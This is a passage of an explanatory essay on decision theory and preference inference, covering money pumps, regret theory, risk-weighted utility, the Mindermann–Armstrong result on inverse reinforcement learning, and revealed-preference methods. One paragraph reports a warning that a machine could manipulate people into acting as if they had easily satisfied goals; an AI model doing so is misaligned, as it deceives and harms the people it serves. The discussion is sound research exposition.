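Both arguments assume that what a person should do at any point depends only on what can still happen. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected it in favour of resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan at the start and carrying it out. A resolute professor plans to refuse all three offers, refuses the assistant job when it is offered, and keeps the full professorship and the $20, while a resolute ticket holder decides in advance not to swap.

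Gustafsson argues that if the professor still prefers the assistant job, all things considered, when they refuse it, they are choosing against their own preference. McClennen could answer that people who follow plans do better than people who don't. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason for making the plan, but at the last offer the professor could get a job they would rather have by abandoning it.

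Making the plan may change the professor's preferences. If so, they escape the dean by giving up their cyclic preferences, as they should according to the argument. The plan may instead bind the professor without changing their preferences, but the ability to bind oneself is an extra option that the dean didn't offer.

The most promising answer is that the professor cares about keeping to plans. If so, "assistant professor" and "assistant professor who abandoned a plan" are different outcomes, and the professor may no longer have the preferences that the dean exploits. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about keeping to plans for its own sake. By the last offer, the professor's reasons for making the plan no longer apply, and the missed chance to keep the job for free is a sunk cost.

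An example by the economist Mark Machina suggests that the past can matter to a choice. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. Abigail wins the toss. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she was indifferent between the same two options before the toss. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from one she simply hands over.

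This reply allows finer descriptions of outcomes to account for fairness but not for abandoned plans. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a person can rationally care about the difference, and acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Without a limit like this, splitting outcomes would excuse any violation. But with it, the money pump alone can't show that someone who hates abandoning plans is irrational, because Gustafsson also has to persuade them that they shouldn't care about abandoning them.

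Another possible objection is that hardly anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, that person is irrational in every situation. In an earlier paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being open to exploitation proves a person irrational, and his own pump works only if the exploiter persists in making offers. However, the ticket holder pays $10 to prevent their own later choice, and people can obstruct their own plans in this way even when nobody is trying to profit from it.

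### Regret

Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, offer an account on which the Allais choices are reasonable. They suppose that people care about what they would have got from the option they turned down. People feel regret if it would have been better and rejoice if it would have been worse, and they take these feelings into account in advance. Let fᵢ and gᵢ be the results of options f and g in state i, which has probability pᵢ. The person prefers f to g when

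p₁Q(u(f₁) − u(g₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(fₙ) − u(gₙ)) > 0.

The function Q measures how much a difference d matters, with Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q were proportional to d, the theory would reduce to expected utility theory. Loomes and Sugden let Q grow faster than proportionally, so one large regret can outweigh several small ones that add up to the same difference.

Suppose Q(d) = d² for positive d, and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.3. A is better than B by 1 with probability 1% and worse by 0.3 with probability 10%. This gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 for A and 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009 for B, so the person chooses A, the sure million. If C and D are separate draws, only C pays out 9.9% of the time, only D pays out 8.9% of the time, and both pay out 1.1% of the time. This gives 0.099 for C and 0.089 × 1.69 + 0.011 × 0.09 = 0.151 for D, so the person chooses D.

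The result depends on C and D being separate draws. In Savage's table, a single ticket decides both. C is then better than D by 1 on one ticket and worse by 0.3 on ten, just as A is against B, and regret theory requires the person to choose C. The theory therefore can't justify the choices of someone who has studied Savage's table and still wants A and D.

Regret can also produce cycles. In this example, a ball is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and the numbers are utilities:

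| Option | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Y is better than X by 1 on each of two colours, but X is better than Y by 2 on blue. With the same Q, the large difference counts for 4 and the two small ones together count for 2, so the person prefers X to Y. For the same reason, they prefer Y to Z and Z to X. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory treats all three options as the same lottery, because each gives a one-in-three chance of each result.

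Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, later extended the theory to choices among more than two options. They argue that a person with these preferences need not cycle forever or lose everything to a money pump. Gustafsson demands a stronger guarantee, because in his example of the dean a single payment is enough to make the point.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

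Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends the Allais choices without appealing to regret. Under expected utility theory, a person values each outcome separately, but Buchak thinks they may also care about features of the whole lottery, such as how bad the worst outcome is and how widely the outcomes are spread. Someone who faces a choice only once is not obviously required to rank the options by their averages.

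List a lottery's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The person starts with the worst outcome, since they will get at least that. They then add each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is their chance of doing at least that well. The risk function r never falls as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that the formula gives ordinary expected utility if r(p) = p. For example, r(p) = p² describes a cautious person, and r(p) = √p describes someone who likes risk.

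Take r(p) = p² and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5. Then

- REU(A) = 1
- REU(B) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985
- REU(C) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.012
- REU(D) = 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

The person prefers A to B and D to C. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B, whose expected utility is 1.04, and D. The Allais choices are consistent with this risk function for any utility of $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99, but no value makes them consistent with expected utility.

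The formula resembles prospect theory's probability weighting, but in Buchak's interpretation the person judges a 10% chance to be 10%, and r expresses how much weight they choose to give to improvements they may not get. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed describes r as a third parameter in addition to probability and utility.

Critics object to how such a person behaves over time. They value a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, taken on its own, at (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24, more than the 1 they assign to a sure million. Suppose they choose A, and then learn that the draw has landed in the 11% of cases where A and B differ. If they can now swap their million for the 10-in-11 chance, they will. But planning to swap in those cases amounts to choosing B, which they ranked below A. If they know the offer is coming, they would rather not learn about the draw, even for free. A resolute person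 could learn the news and still keep the million, so this objection also depends on whether it is rational to stick to a plan against one's present preference.

Thoma and Weisberg raise a different problem. Buchak's calculation treats winning $1 million as a final outcome with a known utility, but life with the money can still go well or badly. Once the theory accounts for this, option A is also a gamble, and they doubt that the theory still supports the usual Allais choices. The strength of Buchak's case therefore depends partly on how far she can defend this simplification.

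Defenders of expected utility can instead redescribe the outcomes to include the risk a person took. An observer then can't simply apply a utility measured in one lottery to another, because winning nothing may have a different utility in each.

These arguments show that people who keep their violations may sometimes have to pay to avoid their own later choices, refuse useful information, or stick to a plan they would rather abandon. Whether this makes them irrational depends on how bad one thinks these consequences are, and philosophers disagree about who should judge that.

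### Gilboa's test

The economist Itzhak Gilboa lets people judge whether their own behaviour is irrational. In *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), he calls behaviour irrational for a person if they feel uneasy or embarrassed when shown an analysis of it. He credits the word "embarrassed" to Tversky. The analysis must not include new facts, since regretting a lost bet doesn't make the bet irrational, or rely on reasoning that the person couldn't have carried out at the time.

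Gilboa contrasts framing effects with imperfect play in chess. He has taught many classes in which students' answers changed with the wording, and no student ever defended the inconsistency, though this is a classroom impression and not an experimental result. A perfect chess strategy exists in principle, but nobody can work it out, and few people are embarrassed to play without it. Framing effects therefore count as irrational for most people, but imperfect chess does not.

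The test has a practical purpose. If people regret a violation once they understand it, teaching them the theory should help them make choices they are happier with. If they don't regret it, the behaviour will persist, and economists should change the theory.

In an example from *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010), two people make the Allais choices, and a decision theorist explains independence to both. One understands and wants to change their answers, but the other understands nothing. Gilboa admits the awkward consequence that, by his definition, the person who understood was irrational and the one who didn't was rational. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, calls the definition "very odd" because it makes stubborn people more rational than thoughtful ones.

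Gilboa accepts this because he wants to predict which behaviour will survive teaching, and the confused person's behaviour will. But someone who wants to know what that person prefers needs a stricter test. The person has neither rejected independence nor endorsed their own choices, so their calm reveals very little. The same may be true of the many people in experiments who left violations of dominance uncorrected. An observer should count a violation as endorsed only if the person can explain the conflict in their own words, or apply the axiom correctly to a new example, and still keeps the choices. Even then, a person unmoved by Savage's table might change their mind after seeing how the coin toss would cost them $10.

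### A risk attitude to infer as well

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, names utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk as the three components of rational choice. If Buchak is right, some people who pass this stricter test have reasonable preferences that no utility function can represent on its own. Even when the probabilities are known, an observer must infer both their utilities (u) and their attitudes to risk (r).

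The person who said an even chance of $100 or nothing was worth $40 has u($40) = 0.5 under expected utility. With r(p) = p², the same answer means u($40) = 0.25. The observer can't tell from this answer whether the person gets little extra satisfaction from money above $40 or is cautious about chances.

In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a way to separate the two. The observer keeps the odds fixed and varies only the prizes. Suppose a person is indifferent between a coin toss for $70 or $10 and one for $50 or $20, and also between a toss for $95 or $10 and one for $70 or $20. The better prize has the same weight, r(0.5), in every toss, so the step from $50 to $70 is worth as much to this person as the step from $70 to $95, whatever that weight is. After measuring u this way, the observer can use answers like the $40 one to work out r.

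The observer must still decide what r represents. Suppose the person's answers show that u($40) = 0.25 and r(0.5) = 0.25, and the observer must choose for them between a sure $40 and the even chance of $100. If r is a considered attitude to risk, the two options are equally good. If r is an error to correct, the observer should choose the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

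## Why behaviour alone does not determine a utility function

In the last example, the observer had measured u and r and could predict the person's choices, but still couldn't tell whether to pick the sure $40 or the gamble for them. The problem is general. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that an observer who knows everything a person would ever do can attribute any utility function to them, unless the observer also assumes something about how the person turns goals into behaviour.

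Mindermann and Armstrong studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's actions and infers a reward function, the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function. The machine could then pursue the person's goals in new situations, or more skilfully than the person does, which it couldn't do by copying them. Most methods assume that people choose optimally or follow the logit choice rule. Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer can infer without such an assumption.

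### Policies, planners and reward functions

A policy, π, specifies what a person does in every situation. The description of a situation can include everything that has happened so far, so a policy can describe someone who learns, gets tired or changes their mind. A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner, p, is the procedure, possibly biased, that turns the reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

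p(R) = π.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume the observer knows the policy π perfectly and knows how the world responds to each action. The observer only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

Suppose a person who is offered cake and fruit always takes the cake. At least three kinds of person would do this.

| Person | Value of cake | Value of fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the better option |
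| Perfect anti-optimiser | 0 | 1 | Take the worse option |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever it is worth |

A host who wanted to please these guests would serve cake to the cake-lover, fruit to the anti-optimiser, and either one to the creature of habit.

The same construction works for any behaviour. Take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that ignores R and always produces π. Then p(R) = π, which proves the theorem. Assuming a particular planner narrows the possibilities. If the observer assumes that people take the better option, only the cake-lover is left. The observer in the earlier money examples made such an assumption by treating indifference as equal expected utility.

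### Why more observation does not help

The cake-lover seems far more likely than the anti-optimiser, but the observer didn't learn that from the choice of cake. If we ignore ties, the person prefers either cake or fruit. A planner specifies what to take in each case, so there are four planners: take the better option, take the worse option, always take cake, and always take fruit. Two preferences and four planners make eight pairs. Seeing the person take cake eliminates four of them. The person prefers cake in two of the remaining pairs and fruit in the other two. If the observer initially thought all eight pairs equally likely, the odds that the person prefers cake are still even.

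Observing more choices doesn't separate these explanations. Suppose the person switches to fruit after a diagnosis of diabetes. The cake-lover now prefers fruit. The anti-optimiser now prefers cake and still takes the worse option. The creature of habit always had the habit of taking cake when healthy and fruit when diabetic. A devaluation experiment can expose an ordinary habit, which continues after its reward has lost its worth, but it can't expose this one, because the habit is the person's entire policy, including how they respond to devaluation.

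*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares such explanations to a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence can change the relative probability of the two theories, but this doesn't matter in practice because engineers could use either. The choice between explanations does matter for preferences, because a machine that acts on the wrong reward function will do the wrong things. A commenter on the post imagines two observers who could both predict people's behaviour perfectly, even though one decides that a coffee drinker doesn't really want coffee and the other decides that people really want heroin and are making a mistake by never trying it.

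The possible losses are large. With the values in the table, an assistant that serves cake loses 1 if the guest is an anti-optimiser. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 0.5. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, saw little new in this part and thought the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

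A policy also covers what people do when someone manipulates them. If a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, one pair describes a rational buyer who wants the product, and another describes a person whose goals the advert has overridden. In an appendix to the preprint, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) warn that a machine could exploit this ambiguity by making people behave as if they had goals that are very easy to satisfy. The machine may expect to gain from this even if it assigns a low probability to the rational-buyer description.

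### Preferring the simplest explanation

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, leads physicists to reject the angels as an unnecessary complication. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it doesn't solve the problem here, even though the anti-optimiser seems just as contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

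From any policy π they construct three "degenerate" pairs:

- The planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and every action has a reward of 0.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

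Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour is a million bits long. Applying that planner to that reward function produces the person's policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If those instructions take 200 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits. An observer can also reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, which gives a pair of almost the same length with the opposite goals.

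Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that any pair people would consider reasonable is considerably longer than the shortest one. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A policy includes both this pattern and people's willingness to pay more for better chocolate. It doesn't include the judgement that only the first is a bias, so a reasonable pair must add this information. Such judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and one person may judge differently on different occasions. People have also long tried to find a simple method for making them.

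This part of the argument is a conjecture. The NIPS reviewer at first called a formal version of it a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but accepted the authors' later explanation. The argument still has a gap, because a reasonable pair can be very long and still be shorter than every alternative. Consider a chess program that searches for moves leading to positions with a high score. The shortest way to specify its move in every possible position is probably the program itself. An explanation of the same moves as pure habit would need to contain the same search and scoring, plus instructions for treating the result as a habit, so it would be slightly longer. If human behaviour is similar, the simplest explanation could be the reasonable one.

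Degenerate pairs that are nearly as short as the shortest pair can still be far less likely. A standard way to formalise Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a degenerate pair 200 bits longer than the shortest pair would be 2²⁰⁰ times less likely.

A chess program has a scoring rule because a programmer wrote one, but the shortest description of a brain might contain stored values, Pavlovian reactions and rules for directing attention, with no part that is clearly the reward function. Someone would have to decide which parts express the person's goals and which get in the way. If 100 patterns in a person's behaviour could each be a taste or an error, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort them, all of which predict the same behaviour. In the sorting with the shortest description, every pattern might be a taste, which would imply that a drunk guest who knocks over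 a friend's dresser meant to do it.

The result also depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that in a specially designed language, the program for the reasonable pair could be the single digit 0. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, but there is no agreed definition of one. The choice of language may even determine whether a pair has a shorter program than its exact opposite, for example if the language has a command for finding the smallest number in a list but none for finding the largest. A language with a built-in vocabulary for human desires and biases might favour the reasonable pair, but its designer would have put the missing assumptions into it.

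The appendix covers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the creature of habit, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one describing a person who follows a habit on weekdays and takes the highest immediate reward at weekends.

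### What could supply the missing assumption

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward function, which the observer can't deduce from behaviour. One is that people usually choose what they value more when a choice is simple and familiar. This rules out both the anti-optimiser and the creature of habit. Inference is therefore not hopeless, and they hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle the rest. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. In their view, this is possible only because people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

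Drawing these assumptions from human psychology still requires an assumption about what people want. Evolution, for instance, does not rule out an anti-optimiser, who always does the opposite of what they want, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An anti-optimiser who wants to starve will eat as well as anyone else. To rule this out, the observer must assume that people broadly want what helped their ancestors survive, which is false of someone who uses contraception.

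What people say they want is also behaviour, so the policy already includes it. The creature of habit may say "I love cake" out of habit. To learn preferences from such statements, the observer must assume that they are usually true. Experiments on choice blindness show that people's explanations of their choices are sometimes false. Morris and colleagues found that people choosing homes could report their priorities quite accurately, but the researchers measured accuracy against weights inferred from the same people's choices. Their result is good evidence that reports and choices agree, but it can't show that both reflect what people want unless we assume that at least one does.

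Brain mechanisms are a different kind of evidence, because the theorem concerns only what a person does in each situation. Brain scans might show that someone compares the cake with the fruit before choosing, which would be evidence against a pure habit. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not unless the observer also had a function that maps a snapshot of the brain to beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong has since argued much the same, on the grounds that a complete wiring diagram has no labels, and swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" wouldn't change how the circuit works. He suggests adding rules for what counts as a preference, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but these rules are also assumptions about how the evidence bears on values.

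This reply is correct but limited, because every measurement relies on some assumption linking the instrument to what it measures, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Part of what people mean by "wanting" something is being inclined to seek it and disappointed not to get it. An observer can use this meaning to investigate which brain states play that role, much as a doctor can investigate which nerves carry pain. Brain evidence interpreted this way could make the anti-optimiser about as implausible as the angels. It would help less with the harder cases in earlier sections, such as whether a liking for certainty is a taste or an error, because people disagree about how to classify those states even when they know how they work.

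### Watching someone who is still learning

The theorem allows any planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a narrower case, in which a person gradually learns which options they like. An observer sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

Suppose someone moves to a new town with three restaurants and rates their enjoyment of each meal from 0 to 1. Their regret after T meals is the total enjoyment they would have had from always going to the best restaurant, minus the total they actually had. A "no-regret" learner's regret per meal shrinks to zero as T grows. Assuming that the planner is a no-regret learner is demanding, and it excludes the anti-optimiser, who would keep going to the worst restaurant.

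The assumption lets the observer learn what the person likes best. After each meal, the observer can guess that the restaurant the person just visited is the best one. An assistant that follows these guesses will have a total regret at most 1 unit higher than the person's.

But the observer may learn nothing else. Suppose the person goes to the Thai restaurant every night from the start. They have no regret whether the Thai restaurant is worth 1 to them and the other two 0, or all three are worth the same. Whatever values the observer guesses, the guess will be off by at least half the distance between these two sets of values in at least one of the cases. Observing more visits won't reduce that error. If the Thai restaurant closes, the observer has no basis for recommending another.

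Imperfect choices can reveal more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a learner who follows the logit choice rule, with estimates of each option's value that become accurate over time. The probability of choosing option a is then proportional to exp(βR(a)) once the person has finished learning, where β measures how reliably they choose. If β is 1 and the person eventually goes to the Thai restaurant on 50% of nights, an Indian one on 30% and a pizzeria on 20%, the observer can calculate

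R(Thai) − R(Indian) = ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51

R(Indian) − R(pizzeria) = ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41.

The person's early, uninformed choices distort these frequencies at first, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the person learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

This result depends on the sign of β. If β were −1, the same frequencies would mean that the person likes the pizzeria best and the Thai restaurant least. The model restricts β to zero or more, which excludes anti-optimisers by assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit rule doesn't capture bounded rationality, since their learner must eventually estimate the value of every option correctly.

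### Biases that only an intervention can reveal

People may also learn the wrong lesson from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an observer who sees only a person's choices can detect when this has happened. In the paper's model, the person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success probabilities. Each time, they draw a success rate for every option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw.

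A person with what Biechy and colleagues call a static bias sees a real success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ then seems to them to have a rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose a commuter has two routes that get them to work on time on 80% and 40% of days. If u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, the routes will seem to be on time on 76% and 48% of days. An unbiased commuter whose routes really had those rates would make the same choices with exactly the same probabilities. Classifiers trained on simulated choices accordingly did no better than guessing.

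In this model the observer doesn't know the true success rates. An observer who also saw when the commuter arrived could tell the two apart, so the result is more limited than Mindermann and Armstrong's, which holds even if the observer knows how the world works. The bias is fairly harmless when u is greater than v, because the better route still seems better.

Confirmation bias can do more damage. With this bias, the more confident someone is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person may stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased choosers had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds. Whether choices alone can reveal this bias is still an open question, but an observer who can interfere with the outcomes can expose it by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. A biased person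 explains the failures away and stays with the option, which an unbiased person would soon abandon.

In simulations, it took 16 rounds to create a difference of 90 percentage points between the two types when the observer dictated their choices as well as making options fail. It took 27 rounds when the observer could only make options fail after they had been freely chosen. The test can't distinguish an unbiased person from one with a static bias who never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), because both see each forced failure for what it is. Biechy and colleagues haven't tested the method on people, and they say real systems should never fabricate outcomes. They also expect 16 failures in a row would make many users give up.

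The theorem still applies when interventions are allowed, because a policy already includes what a person would do in response to any intervention. This intervention works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of person. A commuter who takes the same route every day out of habit, or because it passes a friend's house, would also keep taking it after 16 late arrivals, and the test would classify them as biased.

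## Selecting the choices that count as evidence of preference

Economists often make the modest assumption that some of a person's choices show what they want and the others are unreliable. The observer discards the unreliable choices and infers preferences from the rest in the usual way. One possible filter is to keep only the choices people have reconsidered, but most data come from people who were never asked to reconsider, so economists have looked for ways to sort choices after they have been made.

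### Ranking options without overruling any choice

The most cautious proposal keeps the conflicting choices and gives up on ranking the options they conflict about. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count option x as better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and whatever the frame. In symbols, let C(X, d) be the options a person is willing to choose from the set X in frame d. Then x is better than y if

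y ∉ C(X, d) for every frame d and every set X that contains both x and y.

Suppose a person always takes their favourite of the snacks on offer, but their order of preference depends on when they choose:

- A week in advance: apple ≻ chocolate ≻ crisps.
- When the snacks arrive: chocolate ≻ apple ≻ crisps.

The person never takes crisps when an apple or chocolate is available, so both are better than crisps. But they take the apple over the chocolate in advance and the chocolate over the apple on the day, so the rule doesn't rank those two. Someone choosing for this person should avoid the crisps but has no basis for deciding between the other two. If the person's order on the day were chocolate ≻ crisps ≻ apple, the only ranking left would be chocolate over crisps.

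When a person has a full ranking in each frame, as here, the rule ranks two options only if the person ranks them the same way in every frame. Observing a new frame can therefore remove the rule's ranking of two options but can't restore it.

Choices can also conflict without any change of frame. In an example by Bernheim and Rangel, a person chooses in a cycle, taking a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. When all three are available, they take a. Under the rule, a is better than b and b is better than c, but a and c are unranked because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. The resulting order isn't transitive, but it can't contain a cycle. If it did, each option in the cycle would be worse than another, so the person could choose nothing from a set of just those options, and they have to choose something.

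To apply the rule, an analyst must distinguish frames from real differences between options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red when a friend picks it for you, so colour is part of the option. "Chosen by me on the spur of the moment" is no longer true when the friend chooses, so the timing of the choice is a frame. They accept that analysts may make the distinction differently.

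In the earlier money example, a person valued an even chance of $100 at $40 under one description and $60 under another. By this rule, the lottery is better than any sure sum below $40 and worse than any above $60, and sums in between are unranked. An observer who also assumes expected utility learns only that the sum with a utility of 0.5 is between $40 and $60. In the Allais example, the rule ranks A above B and D above C, because the choices involve four different options and the person doesn't choose inconsistently within either pair. Under expected utility, no utility function fits both rankings.

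Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule ranks more options without ever overruling a choice. Because it never overrules a choice, the rule can't be used to show that a choice was a mistake, for example that the latte drinker should have ordered tea. Anyone who wants to show this must first remove some choices from the data, which Bernheim and Rangel allow if the observer can justify it. They also show that removing choices can be hard to justify, because the choices themselves don't settle which ones to remove. One person would discard the choice of chocolate on the day as a lapse of self-control, and another would discard the choice made in advance on the grounds that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them.

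### Finding automatic choices in a sequence

If some of the conflicts arise because people repeat old choices without thinking, the order of events may show which choices to discard. *Dual Decision Processes* (Cerigioni, 2019) models a person who repeats an earlier choice when the present situation is similar enough to the earlier one and the same option is available again. Otherwise, they take the option they most prefer. Cerigioni calls the repeated choices automatic and the others conscious. Automatic choices are a kind of implicit choice, and conscious choices are close to reflective ones, although "conscious" in the model means only that the person follows a stable ranking.

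A number from 0 to 1 measures how similar two situations are, and the person repeats a choice only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, α. The observer knows the similarity measure but not the threshold or the ranking. The table shortens one of Cerigioni's examples and replaces the numbered options with dishes.

| Day | Menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup, salad, pasta, omelette | soup |
| 2 | soup, salad, pasta, omelette, curry, pie | soup |
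| 3 | soup, salad, curry, fish | curry |
| 4 | soup, omelette, curry | curry |

The person chose soup over curry on day 2 and curry over soup on day 3, so the two choices contradict each other. To decide which one to trust, the observer measures the similarity of two menus by dividing the number of dishes they share by the number that appear on either. The menus on days 1 and 2 share four dishes out of six, so their similarity is 0.67.

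The choices on days 1 and 3 must have been conscious, because the person had never chosen those dishes before and so couldn't have been repeating them. A stable ranking can't put soup both above and below curry, so the choice on day 2 must have been automatic. The similarity of 0.67 between the menus on days 1 and 2 is therefore above the threshold. The menus on days 2 and 3 had a similarity of 0.43, and on day 3 the person could have repeated the soup but didn't, so 0.43 is not above the threshold.

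The choice on day 4 was also conscious. The person had chosen curry on day 3 too, but those two menus have a similarity of only 0.40, and 0.43 was already too low for repetition. The day 4 menu has a similarity of 0.50 to the one on day 2, and the person didn't repeat the soup, which narrows the threshold α to at least 0.50 and less than 0.67. The three conscious choices put curry above soup, salad, fish and omelette, and soup above salad, pasta and omelette.

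The same reasoning works for longer sequences. For each choice t, let F(t) be the similarity to the closest earlier situation whose chosen option was available again at t. Let G(t) be the similarity to the closest earlier situation in which the person chose the same thing as at t. If choice s was conscious, then F(s) ≤ α. Any choice t with

G(t) ≤ F(s)

must then be conscious too, because no earlier situation with the same choice was similar enough to repeat. On day 4, G was 0.40 and F for day 3 was 0.43. The observer starts with the first-time choices and keeps adding any choice that meets this condition. Automatic choices spread in the other direction. If t was automatic, then G(t) > α, so any s with F(s) ≥ G(t) was automatic as well. To find the first automatic choices, the observer looks for cycles and takes the choice with the highest F in each. Some choices may remain unclassified.

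Every step after the first depends on the similarity measure. If this person notices only the dish of the day, the difference between 0.40 and 0.43 is meaningless. Cerigioni assumes that people in one culture judge similarity in much the same way but have different thresholds. The method still works, though less precisely, if the observer knows only that some pairs of situations are more alike than others. Choices can also refute the model, which implies that conscious choices never form a cycle. If they do, either the person doesn't choose as the model describes or the observer has the wrong measure.

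Cerigioni uses the model to explain why firms raise prices when costs rise but often don't lower them when costs fall. After a price rise, customers can't afford their usual basket and have to make a new choice. After a small price cut, they can still afford it, and many buy it again without noticing the change, so the firm gains little from the cut. This explanation fits a pattern found in about two thirds of markets, but other theories also explain slow price cuts. The pattern also doesn't show whether the algorithm classifies an individual's choices correctly.

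The algorithm also treats the first choice in the data as conscious, but in records of real choices, the latte drinker's first latte may be their five-hundredth. It would count a new chocolate bar grabbed on impulse as a conscious choice too. A person who meets Allais's questions for the first time has no earlier choice to repeat, so both answers count as conscious. The model requires conscious choices to fit a ranking but not to satisfy independence, so it removes one source of inconsistency without solving the Allais problem.

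### Learning from people whom the frame doesn't sway

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is most useful when the observer sees the same person choose in several frames, and Cerigioni's algorithm needs a person's history of choices. But observers often have only one choice from each of many people. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show what such data can reveal about the group.

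In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. If they have to opt out, 65% do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
- The people who see one frame are like those who see the other, as they would be under random assignment.
- Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
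- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

The 40% who opt in would also have shared their data by default, and the 35% who opt out would also have refused if they had had to opt in. The remaining 25% go along with whichever default they get. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to share. Calculating this share doesn't require identifying which individuals choose consistently.

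Anywhere from none to all of the 25% could prefer sharing, so between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer it. In the disease problem, 72% took the sure option when it was described as lives saved and 22% when it was described as deaths. Under the same assumptions, half of the respondents followed the wording, and 44% of the consistent half preferred the sure option. Because the wording swayed so many people, the share of all respondents who prefer the sure option could be anywhere from 22% to 72%.

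To narrow the range, the observer has to learn how the people who follow the frame differ from the rest. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing the two groups' observable characteristics, or finding something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily people are swayed but not what they prefer. They applied their methods to company pension plans that enrolled employees either by default or only on request. Among consistent employees, who would make the same choice under either default, a sizeable majority preferred to enrol. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling, so the share of all employees who want a pension is probably higher than the share among the consistent ones. Employees likely to leave within two years more often preferred not to join.

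If the assumption about direction fails, observed choices can be misleading. Suppose 20% of customers always share their data, 30% never do, 25% follow the default, and 25% distrust companies and do the opposite of the default. Then 45% share whether the default is to share or not, so an observer would see no effect of the frame. If everyone in the last two groups prefers to share, then 70% of customers prefer sharing, although a majority refuses under both defaults.

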